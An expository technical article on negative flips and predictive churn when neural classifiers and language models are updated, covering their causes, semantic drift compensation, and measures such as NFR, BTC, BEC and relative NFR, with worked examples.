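# Negative flips and behavioural regressions when neural models are updated

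## What a negative flip is

A negative flip is an input that one version of a machine-learning model got right and the next version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that manages a photo collection. After an upgrade, the software makes fewer mistakes on average, but it mislabels some old photos that it used to label correctly, and each of these errors feels like a step backward to the photos' owner.

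The old model is the one in service, and the new model is the candidate to replace it. Maintainers usually judge the new model by its average accuracy on a set of labelled test inputs, but this is a poor guide to how many inputs the new model will get wrong that the old model got right.

### How a classifier decides

Most research on negative flips concerns classifiers, which assign each input (a photograph, a sentence) one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in stages. Its layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the features or embedding, and the last layer computes from these one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities,

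$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a fox logits of 4.1 for fox, 3.9 for dog and 1.0 for cat. The probabilities are about 54%, 44% and 2%, so the model correctly predicts fox. The margin is the logit of the right class minus the highest of the others, here 0.2, and it is positive whenever the prediction is correct. (Some authors measure the margin as a distance in input or feature space, but the idea is the same.) The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which their logits tie for first place, so a small margin means that the photograph lies close to the boundary. If a new model gives the same photograph 4.0 for fox and 4.1 for dog, the prediction changes to dog, even though no logit has moved by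 more than 0.2. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) links negative flips to small margins, where a slight shift in the boundary is enough to undo a correct prediction.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its logits, step by step until the right labels get high probabilities across the training examples. A team that wants a better model can retrain from scratch, starting from new random weights and perhaps using more data. It can instead fine-tune, which means further training existing weights, either from the old model or from a large general-purpose one. Or it can replace the architecture, the design of the network, in which case the old weights generally no longer fit. Smaller changes also count as updates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) lists extra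 input features and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) among the changes that may affect individual predictions.

### Four outcomes for one input

For any one labelled input, an old and a new model leave four possibilities.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | both right | negative flip |
| **Old model wrong** | positive flip | both wrong |

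Write $R$ for the share of test inputs that both models get right, $N$ for the share of negative flips and $P$ for the share of positive flips. The old model's accuracy is $R + N$, because its correct answers are the ones the new model keeps plus the ones the new model loses. The new model's accuracy is $R + P$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = P - N.$$

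Because $R$ has dropped out, the change in accuracy doesn't show how far the two models agree. A gain of two points fixes the difference between $P$ and $N$ but not their sizes. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 inputs rises from 80% to 82%. The new model may have corrected 200 old mistakes and added none, or it may have corrected 2,000 and added 1,800. It can't have added more than that, because a model with 82% accuracy makes only 1,800 mistakes in all.

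Real updates fall somewhere in between. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on several text tasks and then replaced it with other models. On QQP, a task with about 40,000 test pairs of questions that the model must mark as equivalent or not, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the pairs were negative flips. By the identity, positive flips must have come to 3.17%, so roughly 1,270 pairs were newly right and 1,130 newly wrong, a net gain of 140. On MRPC, a smaller set of sentence pairs, they changed only the random seed of the fine-tuning. Average accuracy stayed at 86.03%, even though 4.17% of the pairs were negative flips. That figure is rough, because the test set has only about 400 pairs and some 17 of them flipped.

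Yan and colleagues ran similar comparisons on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives their results for ordinary training, with nothing done to prevent flips. All figures are percentages of the test images. The last column follows from the identity. ResNet and DenseNet are families of image networks, and the number in each name is how many layers the network has.

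| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained a second time on the same images | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
| ResNet-18 replaced by ResNet-50 | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 9.28 |
| ResNet-18 replaced by DenseNet-161 | 30.24 | 22.86 | 4.03 | 11.41 |
| Twice the images per class, from scratch | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 8.91 |
| Twice the images per class, fine-tuned from the old model | 28.58 | 24.92 | 3.28 | 6.94 |

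DenseNet-161 improves accuracy by more than seven points, yet over a sixth of its remaining errors are on images that the old model labelled correctly. The two bottom rows show that fine-tuning may not solve the problem. Starting from the old model's weights reduced negative flips from 3.98% to 3.28%, but it reduced corrections by more, and the fine-tuned model ended up over a point less accurate than the one trained from scratch. The same pattern appears in tasks where the model must produce a whole linguistic structure rather than a single label. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that, after some updates, as many as three in ten of the new model's errors were negative flips.

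In the remaining cell, both models are wrong, but with more than two classes they may make different errors. For example, the old model may have labelled the fox a dog, and the new one may label it a cat. This change counts towards churn, the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions, but it is neither a positive nor a negative flip. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats changes from one error to another as benign and concentrates on negative flips. That seems right for accuracy, but less obviously right when someone has adapted a downstream program to the old mistake.

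Churn also has the practical advantage that one can count it without knowing the right answers, so it is useful even when those answers are unknown or irrelevant. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention a loan applicant whom a lender would have approved before an update but refuses after it. Determining whether that change was a negative flip would require knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

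### Regression and backward compatibility

Engineers call a negative flip a regression, in the software sense of a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work, not the statistical sense of fitting a curve to data. Programmers guard against regressions with regression tests, a stored collection of cases that they run again after every change. Xie and colleagues apply the same practice to models. They compare the old and new models on a regression set, a fixed group of labelled inputs, and suggest using either ordinary development data or a collection of critical use cases.

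The analogy is imperfect because a neural network can't be tested and repaired piece by piece. In a conventional program, a programmer can test one function on its own, and when a test fails there is usually code to repair. Xie and colleagues say this difference is why traditional methods such as unit tests are infeasible for neural networks, and why checking an update is often so slow that the delay outweighs the benefit of the new model. Yan and colleagues add that classifiers are usually part of a larger system, where a changed output can break later processing. They think this is why companies update deployed models only sporadically, despite steady improvements in research.

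A related idea in software is backward compatibility, which means that a new version of a program still supports the older software that relies on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to people who rely on a model's advice. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients, and she stops checking those predictions. The developer then releases a version with 98% accuracy that makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and goes on trusting it. Per thousand patients, errors have fallen from 50 to 20. If all 20 concern elderly patients whom the old system judged correctly, the update consists of 50 positive flips and 20 negative ones.

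Bansal and colleagues use this to define two strengths of compatibility. An update is *globally compatible* if the new model is right on every input that the old model got right, so there are no negative flips. It is *locally compatible* with a user if this holds on the inputs where that user trusts the model. An update with many negative flips can therefore be harmless to a doctor who never relied on the model for those patients. Bansal and colleagues regard global compatibility as hard to achieve in practice and aim to keep new errors few, so compatibility becomes a matter of degree.

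### Semantic drift and data drift

Flip counts measure changes in a model's decisions. Researchers also study the underlying changes inside the network, often calling them semantic drift, a term used in at least three ways.

The one that matters for model updates is the movement of learned features. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, study a network that learns new classes in batches and no longer has the images of the earlier ones. The network maps each image to a point, its embedding. The average of a class's points serves as the prototype of that class, and a new image takes the label of the nearest prototype. When the network trains on the next batch, its whole mapping shifts. Images of an old class now land somewhere else, while the stored prototype stays where it was. If $\mu_c^{s}$ is the true average for class $c$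 after batch $s$, and $\mu_c^{t}$ the true average after a later batch $t$, the drift is

$$\Delta_c^{s \to t} = \mu_c^{t} - \mu_c^{s}.$$

*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) widens the notion to the spread of a class's points as well as their average.

Elsewhere the phrase can refer to a change in what a label means. If a bank broadens its definition of fraud, the right answer for some transactions changes even though the classifier is unchanged. In work on text generation, it means that a text moves away from its subject. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had LLaMa2-70B write 500 short biographies and found that correct facts tended to come first and false ones later. On their measure, a text with randomly scattered errors would score around 0.5, and a text that is correct up to some point and wrong from there on would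 score 1. The biographies averaged 0.78. The study measured changes within individual texts from one model, which was not updated.

Semantic drift here means that, after an update, the model represents inputs differently or assigns different inputs to an unchanged label. This adds the effect on decisions to the meaning Yu and colleagues give the term. That effect needs its own measurement because features can move without changing any prediction. If an update rotated the entire embedding space and every prototype with it, all the points would move, but every distance and every prediction would stay the same. The prediction for an image near a decision boundary, however, can flip after a very small movement.

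In data drift, the model stays fixed and the world changes. For example, customers start to buy other products, or a hospital installs a new scanner. Accuracy may fall, but there is no negative flip, since a flip requires two models on the same input. The two problems can occur together, because teams often retrain when the data have drifted. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues point out in *Launch and Iterate* that a fixed test set will eventually stop resembling the inputs the model receives. A fair count of flips therefore requires running both models on the same inputs and scoring them against the same labels. If the old model's answers were scored under last year's definition of fraud and the new model's under this year's, some of the apparent flips would come from the change in definition.

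### How the subject developed

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) traces the measurement of disagreement between models to Madani and colleagues in 2004, and *RAGFlip* (2026) cites 2012 work on search engines in which the average ranking improved but results for individual queries got worse. The word churn comes from a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, most of them at Google, who wanted successive versions of a classifier to differ only where the newer one was better. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues added the human user to the analysis and described the problem in terms of compatibility. In 2020 Yan and colleagues at Amazon used the negative flip rate to separate harmful changes from the rest in image classifiers, and an overlapping Amazon group, Xie and colleagues, applied it to language tasks the following year. More recent work counts negative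 flips in systems that are not classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks for them between versions of large language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code generation, and *RAGFlip* looks for them in search queries after a change of retriever, the component that fetches documents.

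## Why a better model makes new mistakes

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss, which is higher when the network gives the right label a lower probability. The old model's answers aren't part of this loss, so two networks can reach the same loss but fail on different inputs. Yan and colleagues write that a new model typically does not end up close to the old one unless its training requires it. Some negative flips therefore appear whenever a team retrains a model, and the changes the team wanted, such as a different architecture, more data or more classes, can add others.

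### Training the same network twice

Negative flips occur even when an update changes only the random numbers used in training. Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer ResNets that differed only in their initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, as the paper assumes, replacing one network with the other gives an NFR of 5.2%. The 6.44% in the table above is the NFR between two training runs of the smaller ResNet-18.

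Initialisation is one of several sources of chance. The training program also feeds images to the network in small random batches, adjusts the weights after each batch, and often crops or mirrors the images at random. Hardware is another source, because a graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Computers round their sums, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

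*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports an experiment that separates these sources. The researchers trained a 32-layer ResNet five times under each of several conditions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On ordinary processors, churn between runs was 7.96% when no source of randomness was fixed. Using the same batches in the same order lowered it only to 7.87%, using the same initial weights lowered it to 5.74%, and doing both removed it entirely. On GPUs, doing both still left churn of 3.7%, and the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 training steps. Hardware effects alone therefore produced nearly half the churn of a fully independent rerun, although accuracy stayed close to 91.7% in every condition.

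The same paper's ImageNet results let us estimate how much of the churn is negative flips. Its 50-layer networks were 76% accurate, with churn of 15.22%. On images that one run labelled correctly, another run gave a different answer 5.87% of the time. Multiplying by 0.76 gives an NFR of about 4.5%. Positive flips must be about as common, since accuracy is the same on average. That leaves 6.3% of images, on which the two runs gave different wrong answers.

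### A new architecture or more data

Replacing AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with ResNet-152 removes many of the errors, but Yan and colleagues still found a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 3%. ResNet-152 gets 21.7% of the images wrong, so the much weaker AlexNet had labelled roughly one in seven of those images correctly. When one ResNet-18 replaces another, the share is about one in five. A stronger network causes fewer negative flips largely because it makes fewer mistakes overall, and a weak old model also has fewer correct answers to lose.

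These figures mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of chance. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, offer a way to separate them. Imagine training the same architecture many times and recording the logits that each network gives one photograph. They scatter around a mean $\mu$, with a spread that the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes. The logit displacement, the difference between an old and a new network's logits, then has

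$$\text{mean } \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{\text{old}} + \Sigma_{\text{new}}.$$

If both networks have the same architecture and training data, the means are equal and only the scatter can cause flips. Suppose each network is replaced by an ensemble, which averages the logits of $m$ independently trained networks. This divides the covariance by $m$ but leaves the difference in means unchanged. Large ensembles should therefore remove the flips caused by chance and leave those caused by systematic differences between the architectures.

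The measurements fit this account. Negative flips almost disappear between two very large ensembles of the same architecture, but the negative flip rate (NFR) levels off above zero when the architectures differ. For ResNet-18 replaced by ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues report an NFR of 4.30% with single networks and 1.95% with ensembles of eight. Chance probably accounts for much of this drop, but not all of it, because the ensembles were also more accurate. Yan and colleagues had earlier suggested, from similar curves, that zero flips might be possible even across architectures. On the later account, that would require the new architecture's mean logits to favour the right class on every image where the old architecture's do.

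More training data has a similarly mixed effect. Yan and colleagues measured an NFR of 3.98% after doubling the images per class. That is no higher than the 4.5% estimated above for rerunning a network of similar accuracy, so there is little reason to attribute most of those flips to the added images. When they doubled the data and moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 in one update, the error rate fell from 35.34% to 23.81%, but 3.56% of the images were still negative flips.

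Much smaller changes to the data also change a model's predictions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained networks on census, credit and mortgage records to predict one of two outcomes. Churn between a model trained on 95% of the records and one trained on all of them was 2.8% for the census data, 2.9% for credit and 0.7% for mortgages. When the first model was trained on only half the records, churn rose to between 4.2% and 5.8%. Accuracy was about the same across all these models.

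### More classes

Adding classes tends to cause more negative flips than adding images. Yan and colleagues trained an old model on 500 of the ImageNet classes and a new one on all 1,000, then tested both on images from the original 500. The negative flip rate was 8.05%, twice the rate from doubling the number of images per class.

A better model can make new mistakes partly because adding classes can shrink the margin, which is the right class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the old logits don't change, adding classes can't lower that highest logit, so the margin can't grow. For a photograph of a cat, the "cat" logit may be far above those for "fox" and "horse" but only slightly above, or below, the logit for a newly added "dog" class.

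Training on new classes also moves the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* draws on work showing that a classifier tends to maximise the smallest separation between its class averages. As more classes share the same space, they have to sit closer together. The paper demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with only two features, so that each class occupies a sector of a plane. Five evenly spaced classes would be 72 degrees apart, and ten would be 36. Once the network learned all ten, the clusters of old classes spread into neighbouring sectors. The new dog class interfered especially with the old cat class, because features that help identify one animal also respond to the other. Real networks have more room because they use many more dimensions, but adding classes still pushes them closer together.

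Results from the same paper give some idea of how much competition and relearning each contribute. In one test, the researchers kept the features of a pretrained vision transformer (another family of image networks) fixed, retrained only its last layer, and doubled the number of CIFAR-100 classes from 50 to 100. Error on the old classes rose from 13.28% to 19.44%, with an NFR of 7.08%. By the identity from the previous section, positive flips were only 0.92%. One would expect this if the main change was the added classes, which can make a correct prediction on an old class wrong but can't make a wrong one correct. When the researchers trained a whole ResNet-18 from scratch with the same increase in classes, negative flips reached 14.04% and positive flips 6.9%, so many predictions changed in both directions.

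The negative flip rate (NFR) depends heavily on the setup. For an update from a ResNet-18 trained on half of the ImageNet classes to a ResNet-50 trained on all of them, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports 6.14%, while Zhao and colleagues report 14.07% for nominally the same change.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Starting both models from the same pretrained weights does not eliminate negative flips. Yan and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. The two models had error rates of 40.69% and 41.06%, and the NFR between them was 7.77%. Negative flips made up about a fifth of the second model's errors, about the same share as for two ImageNet networks trained from scratch. The NFR was lower, at 0.93%, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT twice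 to sort news articles into four topics, but the error rate was only 5.95%, which left less room for flips.

Starting from the old model's own weights helped even less with added classes than with added images. In the update from 500 to 1,000 classes it lowered the NFR only from 8.05% to 7.96%. The old model's knowledge isn't stored in a separate place that later training leaves alone, because the same weights serve every class. Suppose a training step on a new example moves the weights $w$ a small distance $\eta$ down the slope of that example's loss, to $w - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}$. The loss on an old example then changes by approximately

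$$-\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and a step on the new example also improves the model on the old one. When they point in opposing directions, the step makes the model worse on the old example, which is called interference. If the old example is still in the training data, later steps can repair the damage. If it isn't, the damage accumulates, and accuracy on the earlier classes can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

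Yu and colleagues compared three setups to find where in the network this collapse happens as it learns new classes in batches. The first was an ordinary softmax classifier. The second was also trained with softmax but classified each image by its nearest prototype, or class average. The third trained the features themselves for nearest-prototype classification, pulling images of the same class together and pushing others apart. The second setup forgot about as badly as the first, which suggests that the features had deteriorated along with the last layer. The third gained 23.9 percentage points in average accuracy on bird photographs, 32.6 on CIFAR-100 and 42.9 on a subset of ImageNet.

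### Tracking features as they drift

Even in the third setup, the features drift away from the stored prototypes. An image of an old class can then end up closest to the wrong prototype, which produces a negative flip although the classes are still well separated.

Semantic Drift Compensation, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, estimates the movement without the old images. Before training on a new group of classes, one records where each new image $i$ lands in the feature space, $z_i^{t-1}$. After training one records its new position, $z_i^{t}$. The difference $\delta_i = z_i^{t} - z_i^{t-1}$ shows how the space moved at that point. The estimated drift of an old class $c$, with stored prototype $\mu_c$, is a weighted average of these movements:

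$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{t-1} - \mu_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weights give nearby images the most influence, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Adding $\hat{\Delta}_c$ to the stored prototype gives its new position, and the procedure repeats after every group of classes.

Suppose the prototype for foxes is at (2, 1) and the new classes are wolves and boats. A wolf image close to the fox prototype moves by (0.5, 0.1) and has weight 0.9. A boat image further away moves by (−0.4, 0.6) and has weight 0.1. The estimated drift is the weighted average, (0.41, 0.15), which moves the fox prototype to (2.41, 1.15) without using any fox images.

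The estimate works well if neighbouring points move together. *PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) notes that it can go wrong when the space stretches instead of shifting. If every distance from the origin doubles, a prototype at distance 3 should move by 3, but a neighbour at distance 2 moves by only 2. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (2024) deals with this by learning a map $p$ from the old feature space to the new one, which can represent stretching and rotation. It chooses the map that minimises the average of $(p(z_i^{t-1}) - z_i^{t})^2$ over the current images, then applies it to the old prototypes.

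Both methods still involve guessing what happened in regions where the new images are sparse. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) describes another approach that alters current images until they land near the old prototypes, but argues for using test images, which give a fuller view of the drift. But moving a prototype can't help where training has pushed foxes and wolves into the same region.

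### Near the decision boundary or far from it

All of these causes act on a prediction in the same way. Let $m$ be the old model's lead for the right class over some rival, in logits, and let $d$ be the amount by which the update raises the rival relative to the right class. The rival overtakes the right class when $d > m$. For the fox photograph in the previous section, $m$ was 0.2 and $d$ was 0.3. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves a version of this for probabilities. If a model's confidence gap is the difference between its two highest class probabilities, then two models can disagree on an input only if the total difference between their class probabilities exceeds the smaller of their confidence gaps.

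A flip can therefore come from a small lead or a large displacement. The margin-based explanation emphasises small leads, though *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* allows that some confident predictions also flip. Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on displacement. They trained several ResNet-18 networks to distinguish Labrador retrievers from French bulldogs, so they could plot both logits on a plane. Some negative flips lay close to the old model's boundary, but others lay far from it and flipped because their logits had moved a long way. Averaging three networks on each side of the update shortened the movements and removed many of these distant flips.

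This sorting is rough and comes from a two-class problem, so it doesn't establish how common each type is. A larger experiment supports the underlying account. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, split them into two halves, and repeatedly compared random groups from each half on the same image. The displacement lengths closely matched what the normal distribution predicts from the scatter of single networks, as they did for the other images checked.

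Large displacements still follow a pattern. When one ResNet-18 mislabelled an ImageNet photograph that another labelled correctly, the wrong label usually ranked high among the correct network's 1,000 logits, though not always second. For example, a network may mislabel a fox as a dog, but is unlikely to label it a teapot.

Low confidence is only part of the explanation for negative flips. Yan and colleagues tried to pick out flips in advance on ImageNet, using an ensemble of ResNet-18s to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but the measure didn't clearly separate them from other images. More recently, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found that the old model's low confidence doesn't fully explain flips in language models either.

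Negative flips are hard to separate cleanly from other images because even a perfect measure of instability would flag mostly images that are not negative flips in the update at hand. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of training runs label a certain image correctly. If the old and new models are independent runs of the same procedure, the probability that the first is right and the second is wrong, making the image a negative flip, is $p(1-p)$. This is at most one quarter, reached at $p = 0.5$. Otherwise, the image is a positive flip, or the two models are both right or both wrong.

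### Why equally good models disagree

Watson-Daniels and colleagues connect churn to predictive multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform equally well on average but give individual inputs different predictions. They define the set of good models around a baseline $h_0$ as every model $h$ whose error is at most slightly higher:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\epsilon}(h_0) = \{\, h : \text{error}(h) \le \text{error}(h_0) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

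A neural network usually has so many weights that many different settings of them fit the training examples about equally well. These settings can give different answers on some other inputs, and each training run ends at one of them more or less by chance.

Accuracy does limit how far two members can disagree. Whenever two models give an input different labels, at least one of them must be wrong, so

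$$\text{churn} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \text{error}_{\text{new}}.$$

Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. Churn between them can be as low as 1%, or as high as 19% if their errors don't overlap at all. Churn in actual networks is well below the upper bound. For the ImageNet reruns, with 76% accuracy, measured churn was 15.22% and the bound was 48%. For similar reruns on CIFAR-100, with 73.26% accuracy, churn was 26.77%, half of its bound.

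If flips arise largely because training picks one good model among many, examples on which those models disagree should be more likely to flip at the next update. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this by training several equally good models on the old data and marking every test example on which any two disagreed. They then updated the data and checked which predictions changed. When the update added 5% of the records, between 73% and 85% of the changed predictions were on marked examples. When it doubled the data, the share was 47% to 68%, which is consistent with a larger update also causing changes that could not be predicted from the old data.

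The marks narrow down which predictions might change, but many marked predictions stay the same. In the census data, about 4.7% of the test examples were marked. The small update changed 2.8% of predictions, and 73% of those were marked, but fewer than half of the marked examples changed. Building uncertainty estimates into the network didn't make its predictions more stable either. The uncertainty-aware networks in the study disagreed on 10% to 14% of examples, compared with 2% to 5% for standard networks.

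A team also can't expect to reduce churn by deploying a model from a different run of the same training procedure. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that any two models drawn at random from one procedure have the same expected churn against a given successor.

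## Counting flips

Suppose a maintainer runs an old and a new classifier on the same 10,000 labelled inputs and gets these results.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the new model corrects five old mistakes for every three it adds. Whether 300 negative flips is a lot depends on whether one compares them with all 10,000 inputs, the 9,000 that the old model got right, the new model's 800 errors, or the number expected by chance. Researchers have named a measure for each comparison. In the formulas below, $R$, $N$ and $P$ are, as before, the shares of inputs that both models get right, that flip negatively and that flip positively, and $W$ is the share that both get wrong.

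| Measure | Formula | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | $N$ | 3.0% | How much of the whole workload breaks? |
| Flips as a share of old successes | $N/(R+N)$ | 3.33% | How often does something that worked stop working? |
| Backward trust compatibility (BTC) | $R/(R+N)$ | 96.7% | How much of what worked still works? |
| Negative flip impact (NFI) | $N/(N+W)$ | 37.5% | How many of the new model's errors are new? |
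| Backward error compatibility (BEC) | $W/(N+W)$ | 62.5% | How many of its errors are on inputs the old model also got wrong? |
| Relative NFR | $N/[(R+N)(N+W)]$ | 41.7% | How do the flips compare with chance? |
| Churn | $N + P$ + changed wrong answers | 8% to 13% | How many answers change at all? |

### Flips among all inputs

The negative flip rate (NFR) shows how much an update will break. If live traffic resembles the test set, an NFR of 3% means that a service handling a million requests a day will fail on about 30,000 that the old model got right.

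The two accuracies alone put limits on the NFR. Every negative flip is an error of the new model, so the NFR can't exceed the new model's error rate, as *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) points out. It can't exceed the old model's accuracy either, because the new model can only lose answers that the old one had. For the lower limit, rearranging the identity for the change in accuracy gives $N = P + (\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{new}})$, and $P$ can't be negative. Writing $a$ for accuracy,

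$$\max(0,\; a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \text{NFR} \;\le\; \min(a_{\text{old}},\; 1 - a_{\text{new}}).$$

If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one is 92% accurate, the negative flip rate (NFR) must lie between 0 and 8%. At the upper limit, on a test set of 10,000 examples, the new model would have corrected all 1,000 of the old model's errors and made 800 new ones.

When accuracy falls, the NFR can't be smaller than the drop. Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with ALBERT, a variant with far fewer weights, on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Accuracy dropped by 6.33 points and the NFR was 10.74%, so the drop accounts for 6.33 points of the negative flips. Positive flips offset the other 4.41 points, which therefore don't show up in the accuracy figures.

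Xie and colleagues also compare the NFR with the gain in accuracy. On QQP, a question-matching task, the NFR was about eight times the gain. This ratio is unstable because it grows without limit as the gain approaches zero, and it is undefined for the MRPC update that changed only the random seed. Reporting positive and negative flips separately avoids the problem.

Churn counts positive flips, negative flips and changes from one wrong answer to another. In the example, the flips alone make 8%. Churn is higher if the models gave different wrong answers to some of the 500 inputs they both failed, and reaches 13% if they did so on all of them. With only two classes it would be exactly 8%. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* defines a related quantity, total compatibility, as the share of inputs that both models get right or both get wrong, which is 92% here. This equals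 the new model's accuracy only because $P$ and $W$ are both 5%. Total compatibility is one minus churn when there are two classes, but with more classes it does not count changes between wrong answers, such as a fox relabelled from "dog" to "cat".

Low churn isn't a sensible target on its own when the right answers are known. An ideal update that corrected all 1,000 old errors and added none would have 10% churn, above the 8% minimum for the update in the example.

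### One name, two denominators

Yan et al., Xie et al. and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) calculate the negative flip rate (NFR) by dividing the number of negative flips by the number of test inputs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* instead divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right. By that definition, the example's NFR is 3.33%. Multiplying this rate by the old model's accuracy gives negative flips as a share of all test inputs.

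The choice of denominator hardly matters at 90% accuracy, but it does on hard tasks. HumanEval, a benchmark in the same paper, has 164 programming problems, and in one of the updates the old model had solved only 43 of the problems evaluated. If the new model failed ten of those 43, the NFR would be 23% as a share of the problems the old model solved, but about 6% as a share of all the problems evaluated. A reader who compares NFRs from two papers without checking the denominators could easily conclude that language models regress several times as often as image classifiers, when much of the difference comes from how the rate is calculated.

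The share of old successes suits a user who has found something that works and wants to know the chance of losing it. Bansal and colleagues defined its complement as the compatibility score, and Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, call the same quantity backward trust compatibility, or BTC:

$$\text{BTC} = \frac{\text{inputs both models get right}}{\text{inputs the old model gets right}} = \frac{8{,}700}{9{,}000} = 96.7\%.$$

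The formula counts every input the old model got right, whether or not a user relied on the answer, so despite its name it does not measure trust.

### Flips among the remaining errors

BTC has a weakness that Srivastava and colleagues illustrate with a very accurate new model. Suppose the new model gets 9,900 of the 10,000 inputs right, and the old model had labelled all 100 of the failures correctly. BTC is 98.9%, which looks excellent, but every error that remains is one that nobody has seen before. (Bansal and colleagues remark that their score is 0 if all the errors are new. This case shows that it need not be. The score is 0 only if the new model fails on everything the old one got right.)

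Srivastava and colleagues therefore add backward error compatibility, or BEC, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also got wrong. In the 10,000-input example it is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%, and for the very accurate model it is zero. They count this way because other components of a system may have learned to suppress the old model's errors, or may handle them with special rules, and those safeguards may not catch new ones.

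*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* uses negative flip impact (NFI), which is the NFR divided by the new model's error rate. The NFI is 37.5% here, and BEC and NFI add up to 100%. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview*, which documents an open-source library for checking updates, gives an example of an update with a BTC of 89% and a BEC of 71%. The new model got 11% of the old model's correct cases wrong, and these made up 29% of the new model's errors.

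BEC depends on the proportion of the remaining errors that are old, not on their total number, so it can favour the worse of two updates. The very accurate model has a BEC of zero because it corrected every old error, although it breaks only 100 inputs, a third as many as the update in the example. A model that kept all 1,000 old errors and added 300 more would have a BEC of 77%, even though its accuracy would fall to 87%.

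All these measures come from the same four counts, so readers can check published figures against each other. Srivastava and colleagues retrained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on unchanged credit data and reported average accuracy of 70.5%, BTC of 94.5% and BEC of 78.3%. By their formulas, the first two figures imply that 3.9% of inputs flipped negatively. That is about 13% of the 29.5% error rate, so BEC should be near 87% rather than the reported 78.3%.

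### Comparing flips with chance

The NFR tends to fall as the new model becomes more accurate, even if the share of its errors that are new stays the same. Suppose another candidate is 96% accurate, with 400 errors, of which 150 are negative flips. Its NFR is 1.5%, half that of the 92% model, but 37.5% of its errors are new, as before.

Yan and colleagues introduced the relative NFR to separate the two effects. If the models erred independently, the probability that the old one was right and the new one wrong would be the product of the two separate probabilities. Dividing the NFR by that product gives

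$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{a_{\text{old}} \times \text{error}_{\text{new}}} = \frac{0.03}{0.90 \times 0.08} = 41.7\%.$$

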